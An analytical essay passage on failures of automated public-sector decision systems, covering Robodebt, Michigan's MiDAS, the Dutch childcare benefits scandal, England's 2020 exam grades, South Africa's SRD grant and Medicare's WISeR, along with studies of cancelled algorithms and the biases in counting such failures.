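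The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in 2017 but did not stop the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, provided part of the explanation in 2026. It found that one former official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. It also found that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

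The anti-corruption body classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either person for prosecution because key admissions in its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court and it judged the remaining evidence insufficient. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was the minister responsible for the proposal in 2015. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the investigation also rejected the Royal Commission's finding that he had misled Cabinet.

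A department can deceive oversight bodies that rely on its account of its own system. Recalculating a random sample of Robodebt debts from actual payslips would have been a better check, and would have exposed the error in the calculations during the pilot, whatever officials believed about the law.

Compensation took much longer. The first class action settled for A$112 million, shared among around 400,000 people, more than half of whom received less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The first settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

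SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is probably money the government was never owed, because the total is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, including legal costs.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefit, but its system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided whether people had committed fraud as well as whether they qualified. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

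One source of error was averaging earnings over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging assigns $500 to every week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. Even a real mismatch would show only that a payment was wrong. Fraud also requires intent, which wage records can't establish.

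State law allowed penalties of up to four times the disputed amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a bill for $5,000 before interest. Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that the agency's takings from these accusations rose from about $3 million to $69 million in a little over a year. Takings would rise whether the system caught more cheats or accused more innocent people, but a manager who watched that figure would have thought the new system was extremely good at catching cheats.

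Local journalists were reporting false accusations by 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August. In April 2016, the state's auditor found that the agency still needed to give people a better explanation of why it was accusing them, according to the television station FOX 17 (2016).

Two official reviews of unemployment fraud findings in Michigan gave very different error rates. The first, published in December 2016, found that 93% of the computer-made fraud findings it examined were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) announced that it had reviewed 14,454 of 28,000 cases and reversed 6,872 of those, or 47.5%. The reviews appear to have covered different groups of cases, so the lower rate doesn't show that the system had improved.

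Some people may have had their findings reversed for lack of evidence even though they had worked while claiming. About 4,900 of the 6,872 reversed findings, or 72%, relied on quarterly averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, and many employers were slow to cooperate. The reviews are still damning, because the agency had punished thousands of people on evidence that could not support the accusation.

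By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The news site Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

The litigation continued, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek money from the state for violating their right to a fair process. The state then settled for $20 million without a trial. Dale (2023), then the agency's director, acknowledged the 93% error rate in a letter to the state auditor and said that a $78 million system would replace MiDAS. The agency had kept using MiDAS for other work after fraud decisions were no longer automated.

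### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a risk model affected which parents came under suspicion, but the law determined how much they could lose. The government paid part of working parents' childcare costs in advance. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of inaccuracy. Employees then examined those with the highest scores. A second nationality counted as a risk factor, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

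The law harmed parents in a different way. For years, the authorities and the highest administrative court held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs had no right to any of the benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by about €417, but the strict rule required the parent to repay all €10,000.

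Officials also made matters worse through decisions that did not depend on software. They sometimes treated every customer of a suspect childcare agency as a suspect. They also refused affordable repayment plans to parents whom they judged, often without good evidence, to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

Selecting parents at random would have avoided the model's discrimination, but those selected would still have faced ruin over small errors. A proportionate law would have kept most of the debts small, though the model would still have discriminated. Measuring how much harm the model and the law each caused would require counting the wrongly accused parents the model selected and those who came under suspicion in other ways.

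The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in 2017. The court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, and the tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to DutchNews.nl's *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned a month later.

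A second inquiry examined how the scandal could have happened. The Dutch House of Representatives' report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), first concludes that the trouble began with wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending laws. The committee also examined the use of discriminatory risk profiles. It warned that such a scandal could happen again unless officials changed how they thought about people's constitutional rights.

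In June 2026, NL Times (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. At the standard minimum of €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. The ministry replied that it could not tell how many such parents there were without reassessing every file. It had assumed that its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it chose to believe parents who said they had never received one.

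### England's 2020 exam grades

When the UK government cancelled school exams in England because of Covid-19, it asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, to produce grades without them. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model did not use the estimates. It used the school's recent results and its current pupils' earlier attainment to predict how many of each grade the school should receive, then assigned those grades to pupils in rank order.

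Suppose the model gives a class of 20 two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds, and the teacher thinks the top five pupils deserve As. The top two get As, but the next three get Bs because of how other pupils at the school did in earlier years. In very small classes, which were more common in private schools, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates instead.

The model kept national results broadly in line with those of earlier years, which was the measure of success Ofqual had chosen. But a national distribution can look right even if thousands of individual grades are wrong. The House of Commons Education Committee had questioned the system's fairness in July. In November, its *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* (2020) noted that many of those concerns had come true.

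A-level results, which decide university places, came out on 13 August 2020. The grading process had lowered about 39% of teachers' estimates, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. The government promised that pupils could appeal using their practice exam results, but Ofqual withdrew its guidance on those appeals on 15 August. Two days later, the government replaced the calculated grades with teachers' estimates. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said it had become clearer over the weekend that some pupils should have done much better, according to PoliticsHome.

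Teachers' estimates were higher overall than the results of any earlier year, so some of the 39% of grades that were lowered were probably closer to what pupils would have achieved. The 39% is therefore not an error rate. Because nobody sat the exams, there is no way to tell which of the lowered grades were wrong.

Ofqual blamed the policy of awarding calculated grades rather than its choice of algorithm. In a statement to MPs, its chair, Roger Taylor, said that governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also withdrawn grades from similar models. With hindsight, he thought it unlikely that Ofqual could ever have delivered the policy successfully. Camden reports in the education newspaper FE Week that Taylor told MPs the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would accept calculated grades at all. The education magazine Tes reports that Ofqual had preferred socially distanced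 exams, but the government decided against them.

### Why the grades lasted four days and Robodebt lasted more than four years

| Case | What seemed to be going well | Early public warning | End of the practice | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Forecast savings | Widespread criticism in late 2016 | November 2019 | About 433,000 people with averaged debts |
| MiDAS | Fraud findings and penalty income | Press reports in 2015 | August 2015 | About 40,000 people with valid claims |
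| Dutch childcare benefit | Action against fraud | Ombudsman's report in 2017 | Strict rule in 2019, risk model in 2020 | Tens of thousands of parents |
| English exam grades | Stable national results | MPs' report in July 2020 | 17 August 2020 | Pupils behind about 39% of A-level grades |

The pupils all received their results on the same morning. Each could compare the result with a teacher's estimate, and their schools had the records to support them. The 39% figure was public immediately, so disappointed pupils knew that many others were in the same position.

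Each Robodebt notice went to one person, who had no other official calculation to check it against, often lacked the payslips to do their own, and might reasonably have assumed that the government was right. Many people were ashamed of the accusation and told nobody. It took journalists, lawyers and campaigners to show that the individual mistakes came from a single faulty rule.

The government also had to decide about the grades within days, because universities were about to fill their places. It had a replacement ready in the teachers' estimates, and Scotland had already reversed course. Ending Robodebt, by contrast, would have meant giving up forecast savings, refunding hundreds of millions of dollars and admitting that the debts were unlawful. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

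A benefits agency could still give debtors some of the advantages the pupils had. Each notice could show the income the agency assumed for each fortnight beside the income the person reported. The agency could also publish how many debts it raised and what share of challenges succeeded. People with wrong debts could then more easily spot the error and learn that it was common.

### South Africa's relief grant

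South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults with almost no income. About 8 million people now receive R370 a month. The grant's eligibility checks went wrong in the first months, when the social security agency rejected 2.1 million applications because the applicants appeared in the unemployment insurance database. The agency later said up to 85% of those rejections, almost 1.8 million, might have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*.

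In 2022 the government added a monthly check of applicants' bank accounts. Anyone who received R350 or more in a month could lose the grant. The government had budgeted R44 billion for 10.5 million people, but only 5.2 million qualified. Paying them R350 a month for a year would cost about R22 billion. The check had cut spending by more than the budget required, and the government raised the income limit to R624 that August. By October, it was paying about 7.5 million people.

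A bank deposit is a weak proxy for income. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), an opinion article, gives the hypothetical example of an unemployed person who receives money from friends and family for a funeral, then applies for the grant and is refused because of those deposits. The deposit could also be a loan or money held for someone without an account. A higher limit would spare people with small deposits but would not distinguish earnings from funeral money.

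In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the North Gauteng High Court found several of the SRD grant's regulations unconstitutional. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and progressively raise the grant and the income limit. The government appealed, warning that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*.

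The challengers argue that a 33% error rate in the databases and the rejection of 99% of appeals are signs of systemic failure (Roberts, 2026). The high rejection rate could mean that most appeals are weak, or that the agency decides them using the same faulty records. Checking a random sample of rejected appeals by hand would help show which. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, and the government was still waiting for its judgment in late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

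### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026, the US government began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must get approval before Medicare will pay for certain procedures, such as some steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies use AI to help review the requests.

The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves and can earn a payment when they refuse a request, according to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a document from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a newsletter article critical of the programme, says the share can be as high as 25%. It also reports that the agency's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

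*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes two safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. How well the second safeguard works depends on how many patients appeal. Suppose a company would earn $250 for refusing a $1,000 procedure. If one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, a wrongful refusal still earns the company $225 on average.

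The first results look good on the chosen measure. Over six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%, compared with trends in other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers said they could not yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that they saw no significant change in services outside the programme, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the fall.

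Other evidence is less favourable. Between January and March, Medicare officials wrote to four of the six companies about problems including backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denial. TechTarget also reports technical failures and poor communication with doctors. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Cohen's employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes the programme and sued the government to obtain the records, but many of the complaints come from the agency that runs the programme.

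These documents show that the launch went badly in places, but not how often the companies refused necessary care. Independent clinicians could estimate that by reviewing a random sample of denials mixed with a sample of approvals, without knowing which were which. Researchers would also need to follow patients who never submitted a request, since doctors may stop recommending a procedure that has become hard to get approved.

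### Were these failures of software or of policy?

Many people who studied these cases think the software was a secondary problem. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that human judgement about the limits of machines failed. The Blavatnik School of Government describes Robodebt as a failure of public policy. Morrison calls income averaging a longstanding practice, which suggests that the method was older than the automated scheme, and the debts would have been just as wrong if an employee had calculated them by hand.

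The objection is strongest in the Dutch case, where the law could turn a small mistake into a €10,000 debt, and in England, where Ofqual doubted that any model would have worked. In Medicare's programme, the payment rule would reward excessive refusals even if the companies used no AI.

Software copied old mistakes, but it also removed limits that manual work would have placed on them. At two hours a case, sending 20,000 Robodebt notices a week by hand would have taken about 1,000 full-time employees. A department with far fewer would have had to concentrate on the cases with the best evidence. Employees could also have asked for payslips when the averages made no sense. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the automated system as a set of business rules that could not go beyond specific, predefined actions.

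Automation can also make it profitable for an agency to demand money from people who owe nothing. Suppose an automated letter costs $5 to send and one recipient in ten pays $1,000 without contesting it. The agency makes $95 per letter on average, even if nobody owed anything. If each case instead took $200 of an employee's time, the agency would lose money and have a reason to choose its cases more carefully.

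Human involvement alone would not have prevented these errors. HMRC employees handled the Child Benefit enquiries in which thousands of eligible families had their payments suspended. A reviewer told to treat an average as proof of income would approve the same false debts the software produced.

The best remedy therefore depends on the fault. Robodebt's software could have calculated most debts correctly if it had used actual fortnightly pay instead of averages, but better data would have done little to help a Dutch parent facing the all-or-nothing rule. The Royal Commission recommended changes to both policy and technology, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit them. It also recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind their savings forecasts and give them to the finance department,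 which could then test the figures before a scheme began.

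## What collections of many cases show

A system usually gets a public inquiry only after it causes a scandal. To learn how systems end more generally, researchers have collected dozens of cases, and Dutch auditors have asked government bodies to list the AI systems they use or have tried.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, including Robodebt and MiDAS. The team found them by asking researchers and campaigners for examples and searching news reports and official documents.

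| When the system stopped | Number |
|---|---|
| In development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After it went into use | 31 |
| Banned or suspended in advance | 18 |

Many of the advance bans concerned facial recognition, and some police forces may have tried it before the ban. Excluding the bans, 31 of the remaining 43 systems (72%) stopped only after they had gone into use. Systems dropped in development rarely make the news, so a search of public sources would miss most of them. The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence that agencies seldom catch problems before launch.

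Governments' own doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 cancellations. (The match with the 31 systems stopped after use is a coincidence.) Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Most cases had several causes, and the study counts 147 across the 61 systems.

Of the 31 systems stopped after use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 involved a government review or legal challenge, so at least four involved both. These figures probably overstate the role of outsiders, because an agency that quietly drops a failing system may leave no public record.

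The counts also don't show how the systems performed in their first months. A system cancelled for poor results after four years may have worked for three of them or never worked at all. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate the crime-prediction software PRECOBS during a trial, and the evaluation informed the decision not to adopt it. Few of the 61 cases include an independent test that early.

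### Forty campaigns against algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to end the use of an algorithm, 24 of which succeeded. They chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct events, so the 60% success rate is weak evidence of how often such campaigns succeed in general.

They divide the process into six phases, which can repeat or be missing:

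1. **Discovery:** the public learns that the system exists or does harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting records.
3. **Dissemination:** they spread the evidence through the press, protests or social media.
4. **Dialogue:** the owner answers the critics, sometimes only after months or years.
5. **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the system.
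6. **Death:** the owner winds the system down, and people it harmed may seek redress.

Most owners that abandoned a system after using it never reconsidered its past decisions. The campaigns varied enormously in length, as these four cases show.

| System | Start | Discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Luda, a South Korean chatbot | 2020 | Within days | Removed 20 days after launch |
| Tessa, an American eating disorder charity's chatbot | February 2022 | May 2023, after 15 months | Shut down the same month |
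| Pittsburgh's crime-prediction pilot | February 2017 | October 2018, after 20 months | City said in June 2020 that it had ended, 20 months after discovery |
| Takaful, a cash benefit in Jordan | May 2019 | October 2021, after 29 months | Still in use at the end of 2023 |

For Jordan, the point of discovery is when Human Rights Watch began its investigation. It published the results 20 months later. The charity announced Tessa's closure two days after an activist posted screenshots of the chatbot's harmful advice.

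Johnson and colleagues found that owners abandoned consumer products faster than systems that organisations use to judge people. People who use a chatbot can see and share its output, but someone scored by an agency may not know the software exists. Visibility can matter more than how long a system has run. Oregon had used a child welfare screening tool for four years when it decided to stop, two weeks after an Associated Press story.

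### A late ending is not always a late breakdown

The researchers' *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* gives start and end years for 18 systems that organisations used and later abandoned. The systems lasted between 0 and 12 years, with a median of 3. The dates are rough. For SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, the database lists 2018 to 2021, while Redden and colleagues list 2014 to 2020. Using the longer period would raise the median to 3.5 years.

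That median also leaves out the 13 of the 40 systems that were still in use at the end of 2023. These had started a median of five years earlier, and one of them, Spain's tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, dated from 2007. A fair estimate of how long criticised systems last would have to include them.

For 16 of the 18 abandoned systems, the database also records roughly how long criticism took to begin. In eight cases, criticism began within a year, and four of those systems then continued for more than another year. Idaho, for example, began using software to set care budgets for disabled people in 2011. Critics objected within a year, but the state kept using the software until 2016. These delays were often failures to act on a warning, rather than periods when the system looked successful.

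Other faults go unnoticed for years. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that, since 2018, the Dutch probation service had been predicting reoffending with the wrong formulas, using the one for suspects on convicted people and the one for convicted people on suspects. Inspectors reported the mistake in February 2026. The service uses the software in about 44,000 cases a year, which at that rate would come to more than 300,000 cases over seven years.

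In most cases the error understated the risk. People scored too low had little reason to complain, so appeals would have been a poor way to find the mistake. Recalculating a few scores by hand should have exposed the swapped formulas in the first month.

### Dutch audits that included working systems

Collections of scandals rarely include systems that meet basic requirements, so a collection that isn't limited to failures gives a better idea of how common failures are. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covers nine algorithms, three of which met every basic requirement. One of the three decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and one checks benefit payments.

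The other six had faults such as weak security or no check for bias. The court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the auditors picked the nine through a risk analysis, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms fail. The auditors also assessed how well organisations controlled their algorithms, and a badly controlled algorithm may still give correct answers.

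One of the six was the Criminality Anticipation System, which the police used to forecast where and when crime was likely. NL Times reported in February 2026 that the police were discontinuing it, almost four years after the audit. Stopping an algorithm also has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank withdrew one that assessed applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

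The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to a complete count with its inventory of AI in central government, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). It asked 70 organisations which AI systems they used or had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were current experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

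| Performance according to the organisation | In use | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| As expected or better | At least 58% | 58% |
| Worse than expected | At most 7% | 25% |
| Unknown | 35% | 17% |

Up to 42% of the systems in use would be disappointing if all those with unknown performance were doing badly, and at most 7% if all of them were doing well. This range is the closest figure to a failure rate in these sources, and it is based on organisations' opinions of their own systems, which the auditors did not check. A system can also meet its owner's expectations while harming people, as the American cost-prediction algorithm did.

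Cancellation is a poor measure of failure, since organisations were satisfied with most of the systems that ended. Some experiments ended because a model predicted too poorly or the legal department objected, but others ended because nobody had time to develop them further.

Of the 141 ended systems in the Dutch inventory, 121 (86%) were experiments that never went into regular use. Among the cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues found through public sources, excluding the advance bans, only 12 of 43 (28%) stopped that early. The two groups are not closely comparable, because the Dutch inventory includes many low-stakes tools, such as interview transcription software, and the five-year window may have left out systems retired long ago. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most abandoned projects end before the public hears of them, so a search of public sources would miss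 them.

By the same count, organisations had retired 20 of the 140 systems that had ever been in regular use, or 14%. This rough rate includes systems dropped for reasons unrelated to performance.

### What algorithm registers leave out

Case collections lack a total number of systems. A public register of algorithms could supply it, but registers so far are too incomplete. Only 22 of the 433 Dutch systems (5%) appeared in the national register in 2024, although the rules did not require all of them to be listed.

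City registers can be more detailed. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which listed 18 systems in use and 2 that the city had retired, one of which monitored improper waste disposal. That is a retirement rate of 10% (2 of 20), but with so few systems the long-run rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

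The researchers then examined the entry for Avola, software that applies benefit rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The entry describes the data, the laws, the caseworker's role and how to complain. Working with eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices, the researchers identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful refusals, declining performance and claimants being unable to contest a mistake. They did not measure how often these problems occur.

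Redden and colleagues want registers kept up to date and archived, and cite proposals that they also list audit results and the variables each system uses. Archiving matters because a register that deletes retired systems would make the remaining ones look more successful than they were.

### More incidents do not mean more risk per system

Two major databases recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. This 55% increase doesn't show whether incidents per system rose or fell, because the databases do not count the systems in use. Incidents per system would have fallen by 22% if the number of systems had doubled over the same period, but risen by 29% if it had grown by 20%.

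The total also depends on how many people look for incidents and report them. It includes deepfake impersonation and consumer fraud, which have little to do with decisions by hospitals or benefits offices. One chatbot mistake counts as much as a debt scheme that harms hundreds of thousands of people. For the same year, the Index cites a survey in which more organisations credited their responsible AI policies with reducing incidents. Both trends could be real, because the survey covers organisations with such policies, while the databases cover incidents that become public.

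### Published successes and collected scandals

Case collections overrepresent failures, while journals and vendors' reports overrepresent successes, as Gorman complained of his own field. Similarly, Zweifel-Keegan notes that almost all leading AI developers publish detailed results on what their models can do but report only patchily on measures of responsible AI.

Suppose there are 1,000 systems, of which 800 work, 100 fail immediately and 100 look good before they fail. Journals and vendors describe 10% of the successes and 1% of the failures. Case collections include 40% of the later failures but only 10% of the immediate ones, because institutions usually drop those systems before many people notice.

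| | All systems | Journals and vendors | Case collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Fail at once | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Look good, then fail | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Share that fail | 20% | 2% | 100% |
| Share of failures that looked good first | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Someone who read only journals would think failure was rare, and someone who read only case collections would think failures usually follow early success. Combining the two sources would give a failure rate of 39%, almost twice the true rate, and that figure would change with the number of journals and journalists even if the systems stayed the same.

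The way researchers count cases can also introduce errors. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol as one abandoned system because at least one police force gave it up, although dozens of American cities had contracts for it. Counting each city separately would give a different abandonment rate, and some of those cities might have been satisfied with PredPol.

### Following every system from launch

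To avoid these biases, researchers would have to enrol systems before launch and keep following those that ran quietly or stopped early.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before launch | The system's purpose, the chosen measure of success, the forecast benefits, how well the existing process works, and what will count as a breakdown |
| At fixed times, such as 3, 6 and 12 months and then every year | The official results, complaints and appeals, and an independent check of randomly chosen cases, including ones the system did not flag |
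| Whenever something changes | The new software, staff, threshold, safeguard or population, and why managers made the change |
| If the system breaks down | When the harm began, when somebody first gave a warning, when managers accepted it and when the harm stopped |
| When the system ends | The reason, what happened to its past decisions, and whether another institution adopted the same software |

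Comparing the breakdown rates of systems with excellent early results and systems with middling ones would take a large study. If the true rates over five years were 20% and 10%, the study would need about 200 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Dutch central government had only 120 AI systems in use in 2024, and most of the systems it listed had no direct effect on the public. Several countries would therefore have to pool their records and agree in advance on what counts as a breakdown.
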